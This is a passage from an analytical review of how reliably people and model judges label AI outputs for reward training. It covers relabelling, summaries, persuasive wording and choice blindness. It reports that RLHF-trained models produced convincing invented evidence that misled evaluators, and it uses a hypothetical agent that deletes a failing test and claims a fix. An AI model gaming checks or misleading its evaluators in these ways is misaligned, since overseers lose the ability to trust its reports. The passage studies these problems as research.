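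The researchers replaced borrowed captions with commands written for each video. One model describes a successful episode in detail, and a language model proposes commands that the episode fulfils only partly or not at all. If the robot put a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" might count as partial progress and "clean the pot on the stove" as failure. A final automatic check rejects commands whose score doesn't fit the video. The researchers also cut successful videos short to create examples of unfinished tasks.

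Adding the artificial negatives to the training data cut the smaller RoboReward model's average error on the full test set from 1.450 points to 0.845. Lee and colleagues also used the larger model to train a real robot on two tasks. Success rose from 5 to 50 per cent on moving a toy monkey and from 10 to 80 per cent on opening a drawer. The robot did better still, reaching 75 and 90 per cent, when a person watched each attempt and supplied the reward.

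RoboReward does little about errors in the original captions. It assumes that every demonstration fulfilled its instruction and scores each one 5. A language model corrects spelling mistakes such as "palce dishes in the dish rack", but it is told to preserve the meaning, so it does not correct false instructions. People checked every example in the test set, but not the training examples.

*MolmoAct2* (2026) reports that crowd-sourced robot data contain bad instructions, such as "lerobot_test" and "Test run". Another data set has only 104 different instructions for 39,350 episodes. The developers had a vision-language model rewrite the instructions using frames from each episode, which raised the number of distinct instructions across their data from 71,121 to 146,485. That count measures only variety, so the new instructions could be just as false as the old ones.

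*CAST* (2025) uses a vision-language model to give the same observation several alternative instructions, each with matching actions. This roughly doubled success rates in navigation and object handling. Like *MolmoAct2*, it trains policies directly from instructions, so it offers only indirect evidence about rewards.

Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, looked for instructions that describe the wrong task, such as "open the oven" on a recording of a robot closing it. Their method checks the instructions on the most similar recordings and compares the recording with the average for each task. It does this separately for each camera and for the robot's own sensors, giving less weight to sources that don't clearly favour one task. If the combined result disagrees with the existing instruction, the method suggests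 a replacement.

To test the method, the researchers gave 30 per cent of the episodes wrong instructions. When the method correctly detected an error in one real-robot data set, its replacement instruction was right 94.9 per cent of the time. Policies trained on the uncorrected data succeeded in 73.8 per cent of 80 trials. Deleting the suspect episodes raised the success rate to 78.8 per cent, and relabelling them raised it to 90 per cent. Deletion reduced success at placing objects from 50 to 40 per cent, presumably because it also removed good recordings of the movement. Relabelling raised it to 65 per cent.

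Relabelling helps only if the new instructions are accurate. On a second robot data set, a rival method proposed the right replacement for 67.2 per cent of the errors it correctly detected. The resulting policy succeeded in 60 per cent of trials, compared with 62.5 per cent without correction.

Ordinary tests can also hide the harm from false instructions. In one simulated set of tasks, Holk and colleagues found that removing suspect episodes slightly lowered average success, from 86.2 to 83.2 per cent. The policy could often infer the task from the objects in the scene. When they changed the instruction but kept the scene the same, success was 15 per cent with the suspect episodes left in and 30.9 per cent with them removed. A reward model could likewise pass an easy test by recognising familiar scenes and ignoring the instruction.

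The auditing method needs a fixed list of tasks, so it would need changes to work on free-form captions like LOReL's. It corrects instructions that name the wrong task but doesn't add effects that a true caption omitted. Because Holk and colleagues created the errors themselves, their results don't measure how often captions in reward training data are false.

### Judging a run from its summary

LOReL's classifier still sees images from the episode when it assigns a reward, but a judge who reads only a summary of a long answer or an agent's run doesn't see the output itself. Suppose two AI agents each have to repair a program that fails one of its tests. Agent A fixes the fault, while Agent B deletes the failing test. The summary "The agent edited the project, and all its tests now pass" is true of both runs, but it leaves out the difference that should decide the comparison.

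The robot studies provide no direct evidence on how much accuracy people lose by judging from summaries. A proper test would have two groups judge the same pairs of runs, one from the full records and one from human-written summaries. It would then compare both groups' verdicts with an independent check of what the agents did.

A summary can make judgement better or worse. Let $a$ be the probability that it mentions the deleted test, and $b$ the probability that a judge takes the remark into account. A judge with the summary catches the deletion with probability $ab$, which is 0.57 if $a=0.6$ and $b=0.95$. A judge with the full record of several hundred steps might catch it with probability 0.4 if time is short, or 0.8 with plenty of time, so the summary would help only the judge who is short of time. Its effect therefore depends largely on whether the person who wrote it had more time to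 inspect the run than the judge would have had.

Adding judges helps more when they read the full record than when they share a summary. If five judges each have an independent 0.4 chance of finding the deletion in the full record, the chance that at least one finds it is $1-0.6^5\approx0.92$. If all five read the same summary, that chance cannot exceed 0.6, the probability that the summary mentions the deletion.

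Differences between writers can also look like differences between runs. Suppose two runs have the same minor flaw, and a different writer summarises each. Working independently, one writer mentions such flaws with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3, and the judge prefers whichever run has no reported flaw. The thorough writer's run loses with probability $0.9\times0.7=0.63$, wins with probability $0.1\times0.3=0.03$, and ties with probability 0.34. Having the same person summarise both runs would remove this bias, although that person could still miss the flaw in one of them.

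A summary may also repeat the agent's own account. If Agent B claims in its last message that it repaired the fault, a hurried annotator may copy the claim without looking at the earlier steps. The judge then has what looks like a human description of the run, but its main claim came from the agent being evaluated.

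## What people miss when they label or describe an output

Someone who reads only a summary can't notice what it leaves out. Most annotators see the whole output, but they still miss flaws because they lack the knowledge to recognise them, don't have time to check for them, or find the output persuasive.

Take the program from earlier that deletes the newest backup. Let $k$ be the probability that an annotator knows enough to recognise the bug, and $c$ the probability that such an annotator checks the sorting step. Let $s$ be the probability that a reassuring comment in the code then persuades them that the step is correct. They report the bug with probability

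$$r=k\,c\,(1-s).$$

With $k=0.9$, $c=0.5$ and $s=0.2$, the annotator reports the bug 36 per cent of the time. An expert with $k=1$ would raise this to 40 per cent, while enough extra time to raise $c$ to 0.9 would raise it to 65 per cent. If $k$ were 0.1, the same extra time would raise the reporting rate from 4 to 7 per cent, while an expert would raise it to 40 per cent. The best remedy therefore depends on why the annotator fails to report the bug. Real cases are messier than the formula because a confident answer can also discourage people from checking.

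### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects the errors people notice. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer in a particular style, for example authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers then checked each answer for seven kinds of error, including factual errors. The researchers instructed the workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and carefully annotated 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures below exclude answers in which the model refused the request.

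| Instruction to the model | Factual errors reported by crowd workers (% of answers) | Factual errors found by the researchers (% of answers) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |

Even if every error the crowd reported was real, they found only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers and a tenth of those in authoritative ones, compared with over half in cautious ones. The crowd also considered cautious answers less accurate than ordinary ones, while the researchers found them more accurate. Hosking and colleagues note that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

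These rates are rough. The 300 outputs covered five styles, about 60 each, so each of the researchers' percentages represents at most about 14 errors. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their annotations were not strictly unbiased. Still, a few disputed cases can't explain the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent.

Lack of time, as well as persuasive wording, may explain what workers missed. They received £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay exceeded £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. That is too little time to check every fact in both answers. The tone may have influenced which claims they thought worth looking up. If so, both longer deadlines and plainer wording would help.

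A bad first impression can also make people report errors that aren't there. In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer to a different prompt. The annotators rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though neither quality depends on the prompt. Splitting a judgement into separate ratings, as HelpSteer3 does, therefore doesn't guarantee that each rating measures only the quality it is named for.

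In an experiment with 900 outputs, one group of annotators marked errors and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less. People may still care about accuracy, because the measured effect of factual errors would also be small if both groups missed most of the false statements.

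The models in these experiments are now old, but *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found similar behaviour in a qualitative study of later answers. Evaluators trusted fluent, well-structured responses, filled in gaps for the model, treated speculation as reasonable elaboration, and struggled to notice logical contradictions. This supports Hosking and colleagues' account of how the errors arise but doesn't give an updated rate. More capable models probably make fewer factual errors, but the remaining errors could be harder to spot.

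### Three minutes for a long passage

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge outputs under a time limit. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. They received the source passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,800 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

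The evaluators judged outputs from the same model before and after RLHF. The table shows how often they approved a wrong output, counting only the questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF (%) | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading, using people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 |
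| Reading, using general chatbot preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, using two simple tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Wen and colleagues found that RLHF barely improved the model's accuracy but made its arguments for wrong answers more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a false answer because of statistics the model had made up. Programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests. In a pilot study, they had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark used about 34. One program by a trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's.

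Lack of effort doesn't explain the increase. On the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and earned twice as much for a correct judgement. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Lack of knowledge is also unlikely to explain the increase on the reading task, because the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who read the same passages without a time limit.

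Researchers disagree about whether normal RLHF would have the same effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They describe their own empirical evidence as partial, but think the bugs alone are serious enough to threaten the original conclusions.

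The objection is mainly about what caused the increase, so it gives no obvious reason to discard the figures from before RLHF. At that stage, evaluators already approved 41 to 47 per cent of the wrong answers and 30 per cent of the wrong programs. Those percentages could be higher than usual because they cover only questions the model got wrong twice, but they show that careful, paid evaluators can miss many errors before any model has learned to exploit their weaknesses.

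Even specialists still seem to struggle with slow checks. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts assessed answers to questions about scholarly papers. When nobody had told them what to look for, they found it particularly hard to diagnose when a model had failed to use part of a document, such as a figure or appendix. The answer alone doesn't show that the model ignored an appendix, so the expert has to compare it with the document. Several experts also said that long-winded answers made the relevant information harder to find.

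### Checking a sentence against its source

People also make mistakes on short checks. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) runs shared tests of search and question-answering systems. One of its 2024 tests covered retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents and writes an answer that cites them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judgments with GPT-4o's on whether the cited passages supported the answers.

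The comparison covered 45 submissions on 36 topics. Human judges trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology read one sentence of an answer and the first passage it cited, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long. They then rated the passage's support for the sentence as full, partial or none. GPT-4o had the same three options.

On the 22 topics that people judged from scratch, their labels matched GPT-4o's for 56 per cent of 6,742 sentences. Random labels with the same frequencies would have matched 34 per cent of the time. People chose "no support" for 35 per cent of sentences, and GPT-4o chose it for 18 per cent. On the other 14 topics, judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement was 72 per cent. People may have deferred to the model, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the labels were more accurate.

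To find out who was right, Thakur and colleagues had another person carefully reassess 537 of the disagreements.

| How people made the original label | Reassessment matched the human judge (%) | Reassessment matched GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| From scratch | 31 | 51 |
| After seeing GPT-4o's label | 37 | 52 |

If the reassessment was always right, and the original judges were right whenever they agreed with GPT-4o, then about 30 per cent of the human labels made from scratch were wrong ($0.44\times0.69$), compared with about 22 per cent of GPT-4o's ($0.44\times0.49$). Both assumptions are generous. The sample contained a fixed number of disagreements per topic, and the final verdict came from one person, who disagreed with both judges about 18 per cent of the time. The reassessment is better evidence that the human labels contained many errors than that GPT-4o is a good judge.

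The judges could have avoided these mistakes without specialist knowledge. One answer included the claim that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The human judge chose "no support", although the passage gave both their ages as 19. The judges had thousands of short checks like this to make. According to Thakur and colleagues, they overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of passages because they didn't read carefully.

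Judges sometimes chose "full support" for a claim that the passage didn't mention. Thakur and colleagues suspect these judges relied on what they already knew about the topic. If so, knowing a topic can make someone worse at judging whether a source supports a claim, because they would believe the claim without the source.

Some mismatches between a text and its source are much harder to see than others. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), crowd workers who had passed a qualification test looked for errors in summaries. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.56 for extrinsic errors, which add information that isn't in the source, but only 0.19 for intrinsic errors, which distort information from the source.

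A reader can catch an invented name in a summary by matching keywords, because the name doesn't appear in the source. If the summary instead attributes a minister's statement to her opponent, both names appear in the source, so someone has to read the sentence to find the error. *Plausibility as Failure* reports that evaluators often skimmed and matched keywords, which would miss the misattribution.

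Despite the errors in individual labels, human judges and GPT-4o ranked the submissions similarly. Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of how closely two rankings agree, was above 0.79, which means the two rankings put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Each system's score averaged many labels, and errors that affect all systems equally don't change their order. However, similar rankings don't establish whether a particular sentence has support.

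### Crowd workers and professional translators

Annotators' mistakes don't always cancel out in a ranking. The clearest evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers have long used human ratings to compare systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators reassess ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition. Some of the sets were by human translators.

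Their main method was Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which the annotator marks each error and classifies its type and severity. A major error usually adds 5 points to the segment's score and a minor one adds 1, while a minor punctuation error adds 0.1, so lower scores are better. A segment with one major mistranslation and two minor grammatical errors scores 7. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25.

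The competition's raters ranked one human translation from Chinese last of nine, but it ranked second of ten under MQM. A deliberately paraphrased translation into German rose from last to third. The method changed along with the raters, so the change of raters may not fully explain these reversals. For Chinese, the competition's crowd workers had compared each translation with a reference translation and didn't use the original. For German, the competition's raters included researchers and translators.

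Freitag and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which crowd workers and professionals used the same 0-to-6 scale. The table shows some of the Chinese-to-English results, with ranks in brackets.

| Translation | Crowd rating | Professional rating | Rank by MQM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 7 |
| Human A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 1 |
| DeepMind | 5.07 (3) | 3.97 (8) | 8 |
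| Human B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 2 |
| WeChat AI | 4.99 (8) | 4.02 (4) | 4 |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) | 10 |

The crowd gave the highest score to a system that the professionals ranked seventh. The crowd also rated everything more generously and saw smaller differences, with 0.28 points between best and worst compared with 0.45 for the professionals. A developer who used the crowd's ratings to choose between THUNLP and the second human translation would have chosen the one the professionals rated lower.

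Some of the difference could be noise, because each segment received one crowd rating but three professional ones, and several of the crowd's averages are almost equal. The difference was also smaller for German, where the two groups mostly agreed on the order, except that the crowd put the paraphrased human translation fifth and the professionals third. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to rate, while professionals can recognise a correct translation that departs from the original wording.

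Changing the rating method affected the rankings much less than changing the raters. Two different groups of professionals, one using the simple scale and the other using MQM, produced almost identical rankings. Freitag and colleagues cite earlier work in which re-rating by professionals also changed competition rankings. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that by 2022, WMT's tests of automatic metrics were using MQM annotations from professional translators as their standard.

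### Agent runs and the errors nobody flagged

Checking takes much longer when the output is a record of everything an AI agent did. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that annotators need about two hours to check an agent's run on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. An experienced engineer would need about an hour to do one of the tasks.

The Counsel data set reduces the work by having models look for errors first. The researchers collected runs by AI agents on customer-service and data-science tasks. Model judges examined each step and wrote a critique of any they flagged as an error. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then reviewed the runs with at least one flagged step. They could see the full run, including what happened after the flagged step, and sorted each critique into one of three categories.

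| Verdict on the model's critique | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct about the error and the reason | 555 | 49% |
| Correct about where the error was, but with a poor explanation | 289 | 26% |
| Should not have flagged the step | 287 | 25% |

All three people independently reviewed an initial batch of 15 runs and mostly agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.78). A review took about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for a data-science run. Qwen3, one of the judges, wrongly flagged a step in 13 per cent of its critiques, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B when it used little reasoning.

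Human verdicts on the model judges' flags don't show how many errors the judges missed. Suppose a judge correctly flags 80 errors. That is 80 per cent of the errors if the runs contain 100, but 20 per cent if they contain 400, and the human verdicts would be the same in both cases. High agreement between the annotators doesn't reveal missed errors either, because they were agreeing about critiques that a model had already written.

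Some runs received no human review. There were 280 possible combinations of agent and task, and 225 runs contained a flag. If each agent attempted each of its tasks once, people never looked at the other 55 runs. In the runs they did review, people gave no verdict on steps that no judge had flagged.

Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that annotators would have had to do the original, slower evaluation themselves to review unflagged runs. The judges' results suggest that the omissions matter. On the data-science tasks, GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort produced 33 fully correct critiques and Qwen3 produced 19. Relying on Qwen3 alone would therefore have missed many errors that another model could find, and all the judges may have missed others.

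The reverse design has a similar gap. *CLExEval* (2026), a study of clinical reasoning, collected 142 outputs that human experts had given very low scores, then tested whether model judges would approve them. This can reveal failures that experts notice and models miss, but not dangerous answers that the experts scored highly.

### Would experts with more time do better?

The evidence supports part of the reasonable objection that many of these annotators lacked training or time, and that experts with enough time and suitable tools would catch most of what they missed.

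Expertise clearly helps people judge translations. Two separate groups of professionals reached nearly the same ranking, and both put the human translations first. They didn't know which ones were human, so a shared prejudice against machines is unlikely to explain that result. Their agreement helps answer the concern that it is circular to judge crowd workers by how closely they match professionals.

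Professionals are less reliable on individual passages. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* reports that the professionals in the study by Freitag and colleagues had a pairwise agreement of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English. The most lenient Chinese-to-English annotator gave error scores 29 per cent below average, and the strictest gave scores 26 per cent above. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a dependable ranking would need 951 ratings per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese, but a label on a single output is not averaged over many ratings in this way.

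More time probably helps too, but none of these studies varied time alone. Hosking and his co-authors found many more factual errors than the crowd, but they also had more expertise and a stronger motive. In the TREC study, the person reassessing the disagreements knew the task was to look carefully at a few hundred difficult cases, while the original judges had worked through thousands.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) comes closer to testing whether looking longer helps. Raters received a translation with errors already marked and could change, delete or add marks. The results suggest that a main benefit was finding errors the first pass had missed. Raters changed their own earlier work less than other people's. This may mean that they had good reasons for their original marks, or that they tended to overlook the same errors again.

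The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could run the code, and Hosking's crowd workers could search the web, but both groups still missed many errors. A program can pass every small test and fail on a large input, so running it helps only if someone thinks of the right test and has time to write it. Having a model suggest where to look might help, but the TREC judges' increased agreement with GPT-4o is a reason to measure accuracy as well as agreement.

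The evidence for the reply is weakest for persuasive outputs. Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that their study didn't compare evaluators of different ability. None of the experiments here gave experts and non-experts the same deliberately persuasive outputs and the same amount of time. Experts should be better at spotting invented evidence in their own field, but how much better is unknown.

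Even where experts are better, developers may not be able to use them for long. Reviewing Counsel's 225 flagged runs once takes about 82 hours at the reported speeds, not counting any search for unflagged errors. *EuroExec* (2026), which relied on experts to evaluate models' answers to executive decision tasks, notes that the original experts become unavailable over time and that another group would give different ratings. Extending the comparison to newer models then means repeating the whole study.

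## Whether the reasons people write are the reasons they had

Even an annotator who inspects both outputs carefully may not know why they preferred one, so the justification they write may not be their actual reason.

1. People often can't observe what caused their judgements.
2. When someone asks for a reason, they give one that seems plausible, whether or not it influenced them.

A written justification may describe an output correctly without explaining why the person chose it. This is a problem for a developer who wants to know why people prefer certain answers, but not for training a ranker that only requires true information about them.

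Wang and colleagues searched the HelpSteer3 justifications for keywords to identify annotators' reasons. If a justification contained "accurate", for example, they counted it as about correctness. Such counts measure what annotators mention, which depends partly on how much they write. The multilingual justifications averaged only 144 characters and mentioned every attribute less often.

### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

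*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

People also cited influences that had no detectable effect. In another study, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk woman accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

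In a third study, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either friendly or cold. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, while most of those who saw the friendly version found them attractive. The students who disliked him said these traits had put them off, but their dislike of him had actually lowered their opinion of the traits. An annotator could make the same mistake by deciding that an answer is bad, rating its correctness lower as a result, and then giving incorrectness as the reason for the judgment.

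Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by considering what could plausibly have caused them. Their evidence was that people who had only read about the experiments predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. Under their theory, explanations can be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. An annotator who rejects an answer because it names the wrong winner will probably say so, but one swayed by the order of the answers will probably give some other reason.

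The order of responses may have slightly affected annotators' preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6 per cent of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5 per cent. They suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the response people read last made a stronger impression. If order explains the whole gap, it switched the preference from Response 1 to Response 2 in about one task in 40. AI answers usually differ in ways that matter, unlike the identical stockings that shoppers chose between.

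Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some participants might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the factors they tested may not have been the main causes of people's choices. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that their data may reflect demand characteristics, which are cues about how the experimenter expects people to respond.

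*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. A shopper might correctly report that she chose the pair that felt softest without knowing that its position made it feel softer. Her report would be honest but still wrong about the stockings.

### What people can report accurately

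*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence here against the first premise. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine listed attributes, such as a home's size or the amount of traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices.

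The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Excluding people who had used only one attribute, which made their choices easy to report, lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy described that participant's decision process less accurately than the participant did. This conflicts with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people know no more about their own reasons than an observer could guess.

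The two sets of results are compatible if people know which qualities they value but not which incidental details influenced them. Morris and colleagues gave participants a list of relevant attributes, which didn't include position, and 100 choices from which to learn their own habits. An annotator writing a justification has no such list and must find a reason for a single choice between two long texts. Annotators may therefore be more accurate when they report that they generally value correctness over style than when they explain why they preferred a particular answer.

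### Choice blindness

The stocking study shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but it can't identify which of them gave a false reason. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced a method that can identify such people. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and other colleagues, 2006) presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

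In one experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Counting swaps they mentioned in a later interview, the figure was no more than 26 per cent.

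Some explanations clearly described the wrong photograph, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman praised dark hair. Others clearly described the original, as when someone praised a smile although the woman in the swapped photograph was solemn. On average, explanations of swapped choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones, so a supervisor couldn't use these qualities to identify invented reasons. The results don't show that the explanations of real choices were also invented, though Johansson and colleagues raise that possibility as a "radical reading."

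Later experiments found very different rates of detection, so there is no standard rate that we could apply to AI answers. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people who typed their explanations noticed 16.9 per cent of swaps at once, but 75 per cent of participants had reported a problem once the researchers had asked about it after the task. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports a detection rate of 40.5 per cent. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the rate was 34 per cent for neutral faces and 18 per cent for sad ones.

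People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews had ruled out fear of speaking up as the explanation for his results. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested the possibility more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, where 41 people chose between photographs on a computer that swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps immediately. After learning about the trick, they picked out 83 per cent of the swaps they hadn't reported, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened more at unreported swaps than at pictures they had chosen, which suggests they were surprised at the time.

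Ten participants never objected during the experiment. Nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures. They apparently knew these weren't the reasons for their choices. Paid annotators might do the same if a form asks them to defend something they don't remember choosing.

Participants in this study had eight chances to notice a swap and saw each swapped picture for five seconds before explaining it, which probably made detection easier than in the original experiment. Even so, the results show that a participant's silence about a swap isn't good evidence that they missed it.

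### Swapped AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the method to RLHF annotation. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data. Each answer was between 50 and 500 characters long. After some choices, Wu showed participants one answer on a new page, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked them to justify the choice. On four trials per person, Wu showed the answer they had rejected.

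Participants explicitly reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent. Wu had language models sort the justifications by content and then checked the results manually.

| Category | Number | Share | Content of the justification |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Detected | 18 | 9% | A statement that this was not the chosen answer |
| Recalled | 69 | 34.5% | Features of the answer the person had chosen, which was no longer visible |
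| Accepted | 42 | 21% | Features of the swapped answer |
| Generic | 71 | 35.5% | Vague praise that could apply to either answer |

Only about a fifth of the justifications defended the content of the answer that had been swapped in. More than a third matched the original choice, even though the participant could no longer see it. Generic justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", don't show whether the participant remembered their choice.

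In one accepted case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose an answer that traced the name to the planet Venus, which shines brightly in the morning sky. The justification page instead showed an answer stating that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate" and cited the claim about brightness.

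The justification can't explain the participant's choice, because it praises a detail from the answer they rejected. It is partly right as a description, since the swapped answer does make the claim about brightness, which is true of Venus. But it omits the answer's failure to explain the name, and Wu considers the answer factually wrong. Someone who believes they have already chosen an answer may look for its merits and overlook its flaws. Invented reasons can therefore have poor coverage even when each statement is true.

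### What an unreported swap shows

The 91 per cent figure is not an error rate for preference labels. Participants made their choices before the swap, and annotation platforms don't normally swap people's answers. Wu argues that missing a swap and silently noticing it have the same effect on training, because nobody objects in either case. But without a swap there is nothing to object to, so the experiment doesn't show that the original label was wrong. Wu's separate experiments with deliberately corrupted labels test how reward models respond to bad labels, not how often annotators produce them.

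The figure also depends on a strict definition of detection. Grassi and colleagues counted a clear reference to the original picture as a report of the swap, whereas Wu required an explicit statement. If all of Wu's recalled justifications met Grassi's standard, the detection rate would rise from 9 to 43.5 per cent. That is an upper limit, because some of these justifications may have matched the original answer by chance. Sorting the justifications from unswapped trials in the same way would show how often this happens.

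Fifty people is a small sample, and all 18 explicit reports came from 11 of them. Nine others described the swaps only in a questionnaire at the end. Wu gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 86.2 to 94.2 per cent for unreported swaps, but this probably understates the uncertainty because it treats all 200 trials as independent, even though each person contributed four.

The page design also matters because participants couldn't see the original pair of answers while they wrote. Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both answers visible. An annotator who could see both would be much more likely to notice that the wrong one was labeled "selected". Rerunning the experiment with both answers visible would be easy.

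Even a genuine failure to notice doesn't mean that the first choice was arbitrary. A person may choose the Venus answer for a good reason, such as that it explains the name, then forget which of two short texts they picked. Weak preferences are a more serious possibility, since participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin flips. To separate forgetting from arbitrary choice, researchers could show people the same pair again later without deception. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) treats stability over time as one sign of a genuine preference.

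A reason invented afterwards can still be true of the text. Researchers have long relied on this when collecting rationales, which are explanations or highlighted words that support a label. According to *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), most rationale data sets give annotators the correct label and ask them to justify it. These rationales can point to real evidence in the text, but they can't show why the annotators chose the label, because the annotators didn't choose it. The study let annotators choose their own labels, partly because explaining other people's choices is prone to error.

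In the earlier football example, an annotator picked the Spain answer because it came first but wrote that it names the right winner. A model trained on this justification can still learn to check winners. A developer who concludes that the annotator checks winners will be wrong, because the annotator would have chosen the England answer if it had come first.

### The same test on model judges

Replacing people with language models doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wu had fifteen models compare 200 pairs of answers and then calmly told each model that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in 4.1 to 33 per cent.

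Unlike the human participants, the models still had their original choice and reasoning in the conversation. In another version that kept only the choice, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1 had the most striking increase reported, from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still corrected the claim almost every time.

Pressure was a bigger problem. When Wu correctly identified a model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider, the median model switched in 91.4 per cent of trials. This figure covers thirteen models and excludes two because a coding error affected their tests. The judges switched even though they had access to their earlier choices. Newer models may behave differently.

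### Does writing a reason make people more careful?

Collecting justifications could be useful even if they don't reveal people's real reasons. Annotators who know they will have to defend a choice may read more closely before making it, which could improve their labels even if nobody ever used the text.

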